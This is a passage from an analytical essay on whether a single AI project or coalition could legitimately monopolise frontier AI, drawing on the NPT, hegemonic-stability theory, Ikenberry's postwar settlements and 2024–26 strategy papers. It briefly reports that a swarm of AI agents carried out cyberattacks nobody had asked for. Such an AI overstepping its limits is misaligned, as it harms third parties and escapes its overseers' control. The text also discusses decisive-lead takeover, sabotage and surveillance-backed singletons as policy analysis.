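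Gruber's main cases come from money and trade. The European Monetary System, founded in 1979, limited movements between members' exchange rates. Gruber argued in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) that at least two of the states that joined would have preferred to keep the old arrangements. The trade case is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada had a free trade agreement from 1989, and Mexico sought its own deal in 1990. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber suggests that many developing countries embraced free trade to avoid being left behind by their neighbours. These cases rest on judgements about what governments would have preferred in a situation that no longer existed, which are hard to verify.

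MacAskill's plan partly answers the objection, because it also benefits countries outside the project. If benefits for countries in good standing raised C's payoff outside the project from 4 to 8, A and B would have to offer C more than 8 to get it to join. C would lose less, and if the benefits were worth more than 10, it wouldn't lose at all. Whether 0.03 percent of the equity, a share by population and restricted access to models would be worth that much depends on how profitable the project became and whether it kept its promises.

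Another reply is that the old status quo may be disappearing anyway. MacAskill says other countries would join because an American-only project would shut them out of control over AGI and, at worst, leave them with no power at all. If that project would have left C with a payoff of 3, joining for a payoff of 6 is an improvement. But this also makes the eight smaller founders look like Gruber's latecomers, since the United States can take away the status quo they would prefer. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, a later book chapter, Gruber expects the wishes of participants with that ability to count for more. Supporters can say the coalition benefits everyone only if the American-only project would otherwise have happened.

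Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking predicts they won't. But he rejects Gruber's explanations for why states form opposing alliances less often and why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. These objections challenge how much of world politics go-it-alone power explains, but they leave the logic of the three-state example intact, because C's entry would still not show whether C had gained.

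The example leaves out opposing alliances, since C can only join or stay out. If C could build a rival project with another excluded state and get a payoff of 7, it would reject membership worth 6. China might be in that position, and the coalition would then have to offer it better terms, hold it back or accept a race. Smaller countries would have far less choice.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

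The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a few powers can write unequal terms and still persuade almost every other state to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The final treaty lets states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. Those states were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons and accept international inspection.

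The remaining states had some influence over the text. The superpowers' first draft had no expiry date and mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. By the time the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, the non-nuclear states had won an initial term of 25 years, regular review conferences and Article VI, which commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But they could not easily change the treaty afterwards, and members have never amended it. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the support of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of the five can block any change to its own privileges.

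Any state could sign the treaty from the beginning, so it is a better test of unequal terms than of gradual admission. It took effect in March 1970, after the three governments that administer it and 40 others had ratified it. It had 178 members by the 1995 review conference and later reached 191, on the usual count that includes North Korea. France and China did not join until 1992.

Gruber's argument fits only some of these decisions. A state with no realistic prospect of building a bomb gave up little by joining, and its neighbours promised not to build one either, so it could easily have been better off than before the treaty. Others joined as the disadvantages of staying out grew. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if inspectors could monitor all of the buyer's nuclear facilities. Yet in 2008 the exporters made an exception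 for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. An outsider that was important enough had obtained civil nuclear trade without accepting the restrictions on ordinary members, and China might expect similar treatment from an AI coalition.

The treaty also had something like MacAskill's interim term. After 25 years, members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. The same conference strengthened the review process, set disarmament goals that included a nuclear test ban, and called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect, and the Middle East still has no such zone. By agreeing to an indefinite extension, the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to make later renewals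 conditional on progress. A renegotiation date helps latecomers only if they can use it to win commitments they can enforce.

Their frustration has grown since. Review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2017 a group of 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, which made the promise in Article VI harder to believe.

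The treaty has nevertheless been durable. Only one member, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged governments from building one. The treaty's record suggests that states can put up with unequal terms for decades while openly resenting them, as long as most still prefer the treaty to a world with more nuclear powers.

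Members of an AI monopoly would accept a greater inequality than non-nuclear states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those states kept control of their economies and could leave the treaty with three months' notice. They could also turn to one nuclear power for protection against another, as West Germany did with the United States. If a single AI project gained a decisive lead, countries that had joined late would have no rival project to turn to, and their right to leave would be worth little.

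## The case for imposing it after winning a decisive lead

A leader with a decisive lead could found the monopoly alone. Supporters of this route argue that a government that negotiates while it races loses time, and that each partner can demand something for signing. A treaty also binds only the states that join it, so one holdout with enough chips could still build a dangerous system. A leader with a decisive lead could stop that project without the holdout's agreement. With the race over, it would have time to design permanent arrangements, perhaps with its own AI's help, and it could win acceptance by sharing the benefits and limiting its own power. The leader's ability to stop rivals follows almost from the definition of a decisive lead, but whether it would share the benefits and limit itself is much easier to doubt, because that depends on how a victor would behave.

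### One decision-maker for the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an abstract version of this idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. An AI monopoly that only licensed training runs would not be a singleton, but one with a decisive lead might be.

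Bostrom would want a good singleton mainly because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. For example, two states might both prefer that neither build a weapon, yet both build it because neither can rely on the other to refrain. A singleton, as an agency above both states, could prevent them from building it.

He lists a breakthrough in AI among the ways a singleton could form, since the agency that made it could use its superiority to keep others from catching up. But he doesn't recommend that path. He warns that creating a singleton by force would be risky while opponents still had significant power, and he notes that one created in advance could have shared the benefits more equally. Both remarks favour the consent route. He also worries that a bad singleton would escape the pressures that limit bad governments today, because no better-run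 state would exist to overtake it, accept its emigrants or set an example for its reformers.

### Two strategies from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this as a national strategy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's lead in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, and thinks a few months might be enough if progress became very fast. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the side that fell behind, because better sensors could find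 its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers.

He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because each side would have too much to gain by cheating. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained either side little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a side that cheated could win everything, and each would fear that the other was about to try.

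Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years. They could use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. Those countries would accept limits on who could build superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference.

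In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" that combined imposition with a narrow coalition. Democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to take the same bargain and stop competing. Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

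He compared the offer of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology. The comparison also shows a danger in sharing, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI capabilities could leak similarly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers.

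### What has changed since 2024

Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, according to Aalborg University. His plan relied on a two-year lead, but in December 2026 Chinese developers were only months behind.

Amodei's position had shifted by January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still hoped that a democratic coalition with the best AI could "contain" autocracies, and he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. But he ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he worried about, behind the Chinese Communist Party.

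In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly by tightening export controls. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these controls would hold back. The paper treats a lead as necessary for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states, but rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Without one, the leader might never be able to simply dictate terms.

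By September Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives as reasons that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The last of its three steps is for democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though Amodei still wants to preserve the American lead. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reported that he was urging talks modelled on arms limitation. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discusses the opposite of a monopoly, "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

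The US government has sought dominance in AI while holding limited talks with China. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The same month, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. When the two presidents met in September 2026, they agreed on the AI dialogue and incident channel described earlier, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Neither government has announced a plan to impose an AI monopoly on the other.

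### Dictating, bargaining and sharing

Supporters of an American lead often conflate three uses for it. The uses are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the other side says no.

If the leader uses its lead to dictate terms, it can enforce them even on those who refuse. The philosopher Bertrand Russell came close to proposing this in the late 1940s, when he suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons.

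If the leader uses its lead to bargain, the other side can refuse. The United States tried to bargain this way with the Baruch Plan. It had the world's only atomic bombs, but just nine or so in mid-1946, and it could not make Stalin sign. Much recent advice also treats a lead as bargaining power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the American lead to gain time and leverage, and developing better technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other.

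Voluntary sharing needs no agreement, since nobody could have forced the leader to share. A leader that shares income keeps its monopoly and can stop paying. Publishing the model's weights is more credible because it can't be undone, but it would end the monopoly and might strengthen the projects that the leader wanted to stop.

The practical case for imposition depends on the leader's power to dictate terms, but most of its moral appeal comes from the leader's promise to share. Aschenbrenner words his deal as a bargain, but he would offer it only when adversaries knew they had lost. The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), would still call the result imposed, because a powerful actor would have set the constraints under which the others agreed. If China signed such a deal, that would be stronger evidence that it was weak than that it approved.

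### Why a dominant state might supply order

Political scientists use the theory of hegemonic stability to explain why one dominant state might maintain an order that also benefits others. It holds that strong international regimes are more likely when power is concentrated in one state, and that they tend to collapse when power fragments. The economist Charles Kindleberger inspired the theory with his 1973 history of the Great Depression, which argued that the slump was so deep partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to.

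The logic comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Suppose an order is worth B to the world and costs C to maintain. A state that receives a share s of the benefit will gain by paying for the whole thing if

sB > C.

If an effective ban on dangerous AI were worth 100 and cost 30, a dominant state that received 40 percent of the benefit would gain 10 even if it paid the entire cost. If ten states each received a tenth, none would gain by paying alone, and the ban might fail although it was worth more than three times its cost. In the first case, the smaller states would get their share without paying, so they would have a reason to welcome the dominant state's leadership.

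The theory supports imposition less than it first seems to. Two states that each received 20 percent of the benefit could also cover the cost together. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that small groups can supply order in this way, which supports a narrow coalition at least as much as imposition by one state. He also pointed out that a dominant state can force others to contribute, which may leave them worse off than they would be without a dominant state.

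Keohane accepts that concentrated power makes regimes easier to supply, but he thinks the theory leaves out why states want them. The theory can't explain why regimes often change later than the balance of power does, or why some last longer than others. In 1971 the United States stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, and by 1973 the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. The International Monetary Fund, which had overseen that system, survived and took on other work. Keohane compares regimes to contracts that give states stable expectations about one another. In his 1984 book *After Hegemony*, he argued that governments keep regimes after the dominant state declines because maintaining one is easier than creating one.

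An imposed AI order could therefore outlast the leader's advantage if its members came to rely on it, for example to inspect data centres or report accidents. A bare ban on everyone except the leader would be more fragile, because a state that caught up could leave and lose little, unless it feared that others would follow. If the leader's advantage never faded, the order could last without being useful to anyone else, so its survival would be little evidence that it deserved to last.

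### Why rivals might strike first

A rival that expects the leader to dictate terms has a reason to stop the leader first. In a note to his chapter, Aschenbrenner himself predicts a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's data centres before superintelligence gives that enemy an overwhelming physical advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on the danger that states will answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. They expect states to start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and to escalate if necessary to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argue that the threat could deter anyone from trying for a monopoly.

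A simple model shows what a rival would have to weigh. Let p be the chance that the leader will get its decisive lead if left alone, L the rival's loss if that happens, q the chance that sabotage prevents it, and c the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival when

pqL > c.

Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.4, L is 100 and c is 10. Sabotage would save the rival 20 on average, which is more than c, so the rival attacks. If the leader promises enough benefits to reduce L to 40, and the rival believes the promise, sabotage saves only 8 and the rival holds back. But as the leader's victory becomes certain, p rises to 1 and sabotage saves 16, so the rival attacks despite the promise.

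This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's timing. He would make the offer once victory was clear, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack, but that is also when the rival has most to gain from attacking. The offer would prevent an attack only if it was very generous or if the leader had already lowered q by protecting its data centres well.

Supporters can reply that sabotage may only delay the leader, which could spread its computing across many sites and threaten to retaliate. Rivals may also misjudge how close the leader is, especially if the decisive progress comes from algorithms, which satellites can't detect. These points make a successful attack less likely, but a government that misjudges the situation could still attempt one and start a war. The danger is greatest when a rival is close behind, has nuclear weapons and believes that the leader means to dominate it. China in 2026 met the first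 two conditions, and American talk of dominance made the third more likely.

Rivals could also respond without attacking a data centre. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal model weights or take shortcuts on safety to catch up. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Beijing might try to stop the United States from turning better models into real-world advantages, and that other countries might seek nuclear weapons to offset AI they couldn't match. The July 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes such a struggle more likely. Aschenbrenner would answer that the rivalry exists whatever anyone writes. But a leader that announced that it intended to dictate terms would give its rivals a reason to act that they might otherwise lack.

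The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that a race to AGI might have no winner. If developers got there before anyone knew how to control it, the leading country could lose control along with everyone else. The best reply is that a large lead gives the leader time to solve the control problem, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead. A lead of a few months would allow much less caution.

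### Promises made before victory

Before it wins, the leader has good reasons to promise moderation, since the promise might keep rivals from attacking and persuade allies to help. Those reasons disappear once it wins, because nobody can attack it and it no longer needs help. Rivals can foresee this, so they may discount the promise. Some victors in major wars have restrained themselves, but none had a lead that nobody could ever hope to close.

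One reply is that the leader could easily afford to be generous. If AI made its economy ten times larger, it could give away a tenth of its output and still have nine times as much as before. A modestly altruistic government might do that without outside pressure.

Power would be harder to share than money. Aschenbrenner's deal promises other countries noninterference in their affairs but bars them from building superintelligence, and the leader could enforce that ban only by interfering. A rival would have to trust the leader and its successors not to use the same inspectors and threats to win disputes over trade or territory. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could help a range of actors seize power by surprise, partly because automated weapons might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. Even a president's sincere promise would do little to protect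 rivals if someone else took control of the AI.

A better reply is for the leader to give others some leverage over it before it wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explores a way to do this without a national project. Private companies would develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including those from rival powers, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its commitments. Foreign shareholders would also have a financial reason to want the companies to succeed.

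Bostrom's safeguards would work best while other states still had the strength to use them. If the company's AI could disarm every other military, a government might be unable to seize even a data centre on its own territory. The leader would therefore have to bargain during the race, accepting constraints while its rivals could still enforce them. The more credible its promises became, the less bargaining it would avoid by choosing imposition over a coalition or a treaty.

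### The cost of watching and paying

An imposed order gives the losers a reason to escape it, so the leader must keep watching them, paying them or both. The aftermath of the Gulf War shows how much effort this can take, even when the victor is overwhelmingly stronger. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in 1991. Inspectors worked there until 1998, and American and allied aircraft patrolled over Iraq for more than a decade. The victors' technological superiority had won the war quickly, but it did not enable them to establish what weapons Iraq still had. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, largely over suspected stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

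AI might greatly reduce the cost of surveillance. Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies today rely on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. AI could remove that check. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable". The leader could also afford payments more easily as its economy grew.

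The leader might be able to monitor chips instead of people. Large data centres are hard to hide, and a monopoly limited to frontier AI could avoid interfering with the rest of life. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to build a given system falls threefold each year. If that continued, a developer could build the same system after five years with 1/243 of the computation. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines or suppress the research that reduced computing needs, so enforcement would become more intrusive over time.

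Cheap surveillance therefore answers the objection about durability but strengthens the one about legitimacy. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, proposes giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition. A leader that imposed a monopoly could try to earn that wider acceptance through good results. But if it could also detect and suppress most opposition, no one, including the leader, could easily tell whether people accepted its rule or had only stopped resisting.

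## Whether a dominant power can bind itself: settlements after major wars

States that win major wars face a weaker version of the AI leader's problem. Their new power frightens allies as well as enemies, and a promise to use it moderately is easy to make. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2000) that some victors have made such promises believable by working through international institutions that limit them. If his argument extends to AI, other countries would have some reason to trust a leading state that offered to share control of an AI monopoly.

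### The victor's bargain

In Ikenberry's account, a victor has three choices. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win one dispute after another. It can abandon them, going home and leaving them to settle the peace. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they support willingly.

The third choice requires a bargain in which the victor accepts limits on how it uses its power and commits to staying involved, while weaker states accept the order and the victor's leading place in it. The weaker states get some protection against domination and abandonment. The victor spends less on forcing others to comply and keeps some of its advantages after its strength has faded. Ikenberry's victor has that later period in mind from the start because it is "sitting on a declining power base", a phrase Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized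 Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters about the book.

Ikenberry sorts international orders into three types. In a *balance-of-power* order, states restrain one another with weapons and alliances. In a *hegemonic* order, one dominant state organises the rest through threats and rewards. In a *constitutional* order, agreed rules and institutions limit what even the strongest state can do with an advantage. Similarly, a party that wins an election in a stable democracy governs for a few years but can't abolish the opposition, so the losers can safely accept defeat. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions." An AI monopoly would make a constitutional order hard to build, because whoever controlled it might gain more than any victor has gained from a war.

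Weaker states still need a reason to believe the victor. Ikenberry thinks democracies can reassure them better than other governments, because foreigners can watch a democracy make policy and lobby its officials before it decides. He also thinks institutions are "sticky" because governments build routines around them, which makes them harder to replace over time. He expects binding institutions to work best among democracies and when the gap in power is wide. A wide gap gives the victor more to offer and weaker states more to fear if they refuse.

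In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), the historian J. M. Roberts doubted that democracies are especially good at keeping promises. He recalled that nineteenth-century European statesmen often complained that British governments could not commit their successors. Foreigners may clearly see a democracy make a promise, but voters can then replace the people who made it.

### What the victors offered in 1815, 1919 and 1945

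Britain came out of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 with the strongest navy and the most money. It gave back many of the colonies it had captured, supported moderate terms for France, and joined Austria, Prussia and Russia in an alliance whose members agreed to meet regularly. A more ambitious proposal for a general guarantee of security failed. Ikenberry thinks this was because the governments were undemocratic and so could not make binding commitments, and he gives the eccentric foreign policy of Tsar Alexander I as the clearest example. By 1822 Britain had fallen out with its partners over their readiness to suppress revolutions abroad.

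Yet the great powers did not fight one another until the Crimean War, almost forty years after the settlement. Their governments, mostly monarchies, had shown considerable restraint without democracy. Nau thinks Austria, Prussia and Russia could build a significant institution, the Holy Alliance, because their rulers agreed on what made a government legitimate. If so, similar political systems may matter as much as democratic ones. Neither condition would help the United States and China reach a bargain over AI.

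In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, whose members would protect one another's territory and independence. The United States and Britain also promised to defend France against a German attack, and in exchange France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany. The US Senate then rejected the peace treaty, which contained the League's covenant, and never voted on the promise to France. Britain's promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed too.

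Ikenberry believes that a bargain was possible in 1919, and blames its failure largely on Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. Roberts points out that this power was disappearing, because the United States demobilised its army when the treaty talks had hardly begun. The episode also shows a difficulty with democratic promises. Senate approval would have made the American commitment harder to reverse, but the need for approval prevented the United States from making the commitment at all.

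For the peace after the Second World War, President Franklin Roosevelt first had in mind something closer to a monopoly of force. Trachtenberg (2025), in *The Rules-Based International Order*, describes his plan for "Four Policemen", in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China would keep the peace while every other country, including France, disarmed. Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister in 1942 that the four could blockade a country that menaced the peace, and bomb it if it still refused to give way. The plan depended on this narrow coalition staying united, and by 1946 its members were dividing into hostile camps.

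The order that the United States built with its allies between 1944 and 1951 fits Ikenberry's theory best. The United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and an alliance with Japan. Western European governments feared that the Americans would go home, as they had after the First World War, and wanted institutions that would keep the United States involved. The Soviet threat gave these countries another reason to cooperate, so Ikenberry treats the years after the Cold War as a better test. When he wrote the book, the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been in three centuries, but its allies had neither left the order nor formed a coalition against the United States.

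The Soviet Union stayed outside this bargain and controlled Eastern Europe with its own army. Glaser (2019) criticises the idea of a liberal international order as "inward looking" because it concerns relations among members and explains little about states outside. Ikenberry argues that Western institutions did affect one outsider, by reassuring Soviet leaders that the West was less likely to exploit them and so making them readier to accept a united Germany in NATO. But that reassurance came after four decades of nuclear confrontation. An American-led AI coalition could likewise satisfy its members while leaving China with strong reasons to race against it.

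### Whether institutions restrained the United States

The political scientist Randall Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubted that institutions could effectively limit a hegemon. He argued that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." An institution that relies on the strongest state for money and force can bind weaker members but is that state's instrument, while an independent one lacks the power to stop that state from doing what it wants. He thought America's allies had stayed because they trusted its intentions, not because they believed institutions protected them from its power.

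NATO's history supports part of each position. In the bargain Ikenberry describes, the United States promised not to abandon Europe and not to dominate it. Trachtenberg agrees that NATO strengthened the first promise, because a formal alliance with many members made the commitment more permanent than American troops in West Germany alone could have. But he finds that NATO did little to constrain the United States. Washington set up its own military command in Europe so that it could act without the alliance if necessary. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, it consulted Britain and France about what to do if the Soviet side cut off access to the city, but was prepared to act without them.

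European governments sometimes stopped the United States from getting its way. In 1950 Washington pressed for the rapid rearmament of West Germany and threatened to withhold combat troops from Europe if its allies refused. The Europeans, especially the Germans, still refused to cooperate, and the Americans changed course. In 1954 France declined to ratify the treaty for a European Defence Community, which the Eisenhower administration had strongly supported. Trachtenberg attributes these successes to politics, because the United States could not build an effective counterweight to Soviet power without its allies' cooperation, and this gave them far more leverage than NATO's rules did.

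Ikenberry answers this kind of criticism by appealing to stickiness. He argues that if cooperation is deep enough, cheating either can't happen or won't matter much. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a stronger defence in the exchange with Nau and Schweller. He argued that institutions can change what states want and are able to do long before a crisis arrives. Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status during the Cold War. As a result, a German chancellor can't consider using them in a crisis.

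Jervis nevertheless accepted that institutions are too weak to restrain a major power whose leaders decide to break the rules. He also thought that America's power and insularity let it resist much of the influence he described. His best examples concern the weaker members, yet an AI monopoly would most need to restrain its strongest member. His argument still suggests that an agreement could more easily prevent a country from developing a dangerous capability than stop it from using one.

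Schweller proposed a way to test the disagreement. If Jervis is right about learning and habit, states should depart from institutional rules less often over time, even as the hegemon weakens. If they depart more often once the hegemon is clearly in decline, the institutions probably mattered less than Jervis believed.

### American withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since withdrawn from dozens of international bodies. In early 2025 President Trump began withdrawing it from the World Health Organization (WHO), left the UN Human Rights Council and ordered a review of every international organisation it belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he told agencies to leave 35 organisations outside the UN system and 31 within it, according to the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). They ranged from the UN climate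 convention and the International Law Commission to the International Cotton Advisory Committee. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House complained of "global governance, and ideological programs that conflict with U.S. sovereignty". In September the administration left a European anti-corruption body that only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

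The United States stayed in some international institutions. In September 2026 it paid $725 million in overdue UN dues, enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly, but it still owed $4.2 billion. Trump did not threaten to leave the UN entirely in his speech to the Assembly that month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026). The January list did not include NATO, the Security Council or the IMF. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the IMF to block major changes.

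A powerful state may therefore stay in an institution because the institution adds to its power. Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) report in *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* that the administration has used its permanent Security Council seat to push to close peacekeeping missions. They think this selective approach is speeding up the destruction of the UN's peace and security work. If an AI monopoly gave its leading member similar privileges, that member might stay for decades without accepting much restraint.

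These events support Schweller, but they are an imperfect test. Many of the bodies on the January list only advised governments or collected information, so they had never restrained the United States much. One administration's decisions also don't make a long trend, and the next president could reverse some of them. Schweller's test requires a hegemon in clear decline. The United States has lost ground to China, but it remains the strongest military power and leads in AI. The withdrawals do show how easily a president can leave international bodies and treaties. The Senate had approved the climate convention in 1992, but Trump did not ask for its approval before ordering the withdrawal.

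Ikenberry has become less confident that the postwar order will survive. He wrote of a "radical assault" on it in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), during Trump's first term. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), an interview with Maben, he said a collapse had become more likely and that Trump's second administration was actively trying to dismantle the system. But he also called international institutions "very hard to kill". He expects the WHO and the trade bodies to survive without the United States, perhaps with less money or more Chinese influence, and hopes a later American government will return to them.

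Schweller asked whether institutions could bind the hegemon, and an institution can survive without doing so. This distinction matters more for AI than for health. The WHO can still track diseases in other countries without American membership, but an AI monopoly that lost its leading developer would no longer be a monopoly, even if all its other members stayed.

Some of Ikenberry's critics expect weaker institutions but no general breakdown. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) predicts overlapping regional orders with weakened universal institutions at the centre. Trachtenberg is less attached to the old order. He credits the relative peace of the Cold War to an eventual understanding with the Soviet Union, based on respect for its power and interests. A similar approach to AI would start with a limited agreement between Washington and Beijing, without requiring either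 to trust an institution led by the other.

Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that leaders in the United States, China and Russia have concentrated foreign policy in their own hands and weakened the officials and advisers who might restrain them. Their decisions have become harder to predict, so other governments have less reason to rely on their commitments. This is consistent with Ikenberry's theory that open government and domestic checks make a strong state's promises believable. A country that loses those checks would lose some of its ability to bind itself.

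Ikenberry wants Congress to restore the checks, particularly over tariffs and security. For example, a 2023 law bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But Ikenberry acknowledges that a president could make NATO less useful without formally leaving it. Congress could protect American membership of an AI monopoly in the same way, but a president might still withhold money, ignore inspectors or move the best researchers to a national project. Ikenberry also warns that mistrust will outlast Trump, because other governments now know that voters can return such a president to office.

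### How long the leader expects to dominate

In Ikenberry's account, the victor has a selfish reason to accept limits because it expects to weaken. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on that expectation.

Suppose a leader that dominates gets 80 a year while its dominance lasts and 20 a year afterwards. A leader that binds itself gets 60 a year forever. That is 20 a year less at first, but 40 a year more once its dominance would have ended. The leader discounts the future, valuing a gain next year at 0.95 times the same gain this year.

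A payoff of 1 a year for ever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Binding is therefore worth 60 × 20 = 1,200. If dominance lasts T years, the payoffs after it ends make up a fraction 0.95ᵀ of the value of a constant stream, and the earlier payoffs make up the rest. The value of dominating is

20 × [80(1 − 0.95ᵀ) + 20 × 0.95ᵀ] = 20 × (80 − 60 × 0.95ᵀ).

Binding is worth more when

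60 > 80 − 60 × 0.95ᵀ, or 0.95ᵀ > 1/3.

Taking logarithms gives T < ln 3 / (−ln 0.95) ≈ 21.4, so the leader does better by binding itself only if it expects to dominate for less than about 21 years.

| Years of dominance | Value of dominating | Value of binding |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 882 | 1,200 |
| 21 | 1,191 | 1,200 |
| 22 | 1,212 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 1,342 | 1,200 |
| For ever | 1,600 | 1,200 |

The threshold depends heavily on the leader's patience. With a discount factor of 0.90 it falls to about 10 years, and with 0.99 it rises to about 109. A leader that cares about the distant future will bind itself even if it expects to dominate for a long time, provided it expects its dominance to end.

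An AI leader may not expect that. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which binding itself is not worthwhile however patient the leader is. Even a leader unsure of permanence, who thought its dominance would last either ten years or forever, would do better on average by dominating once the chance of permanence exceeded about 44 percent.

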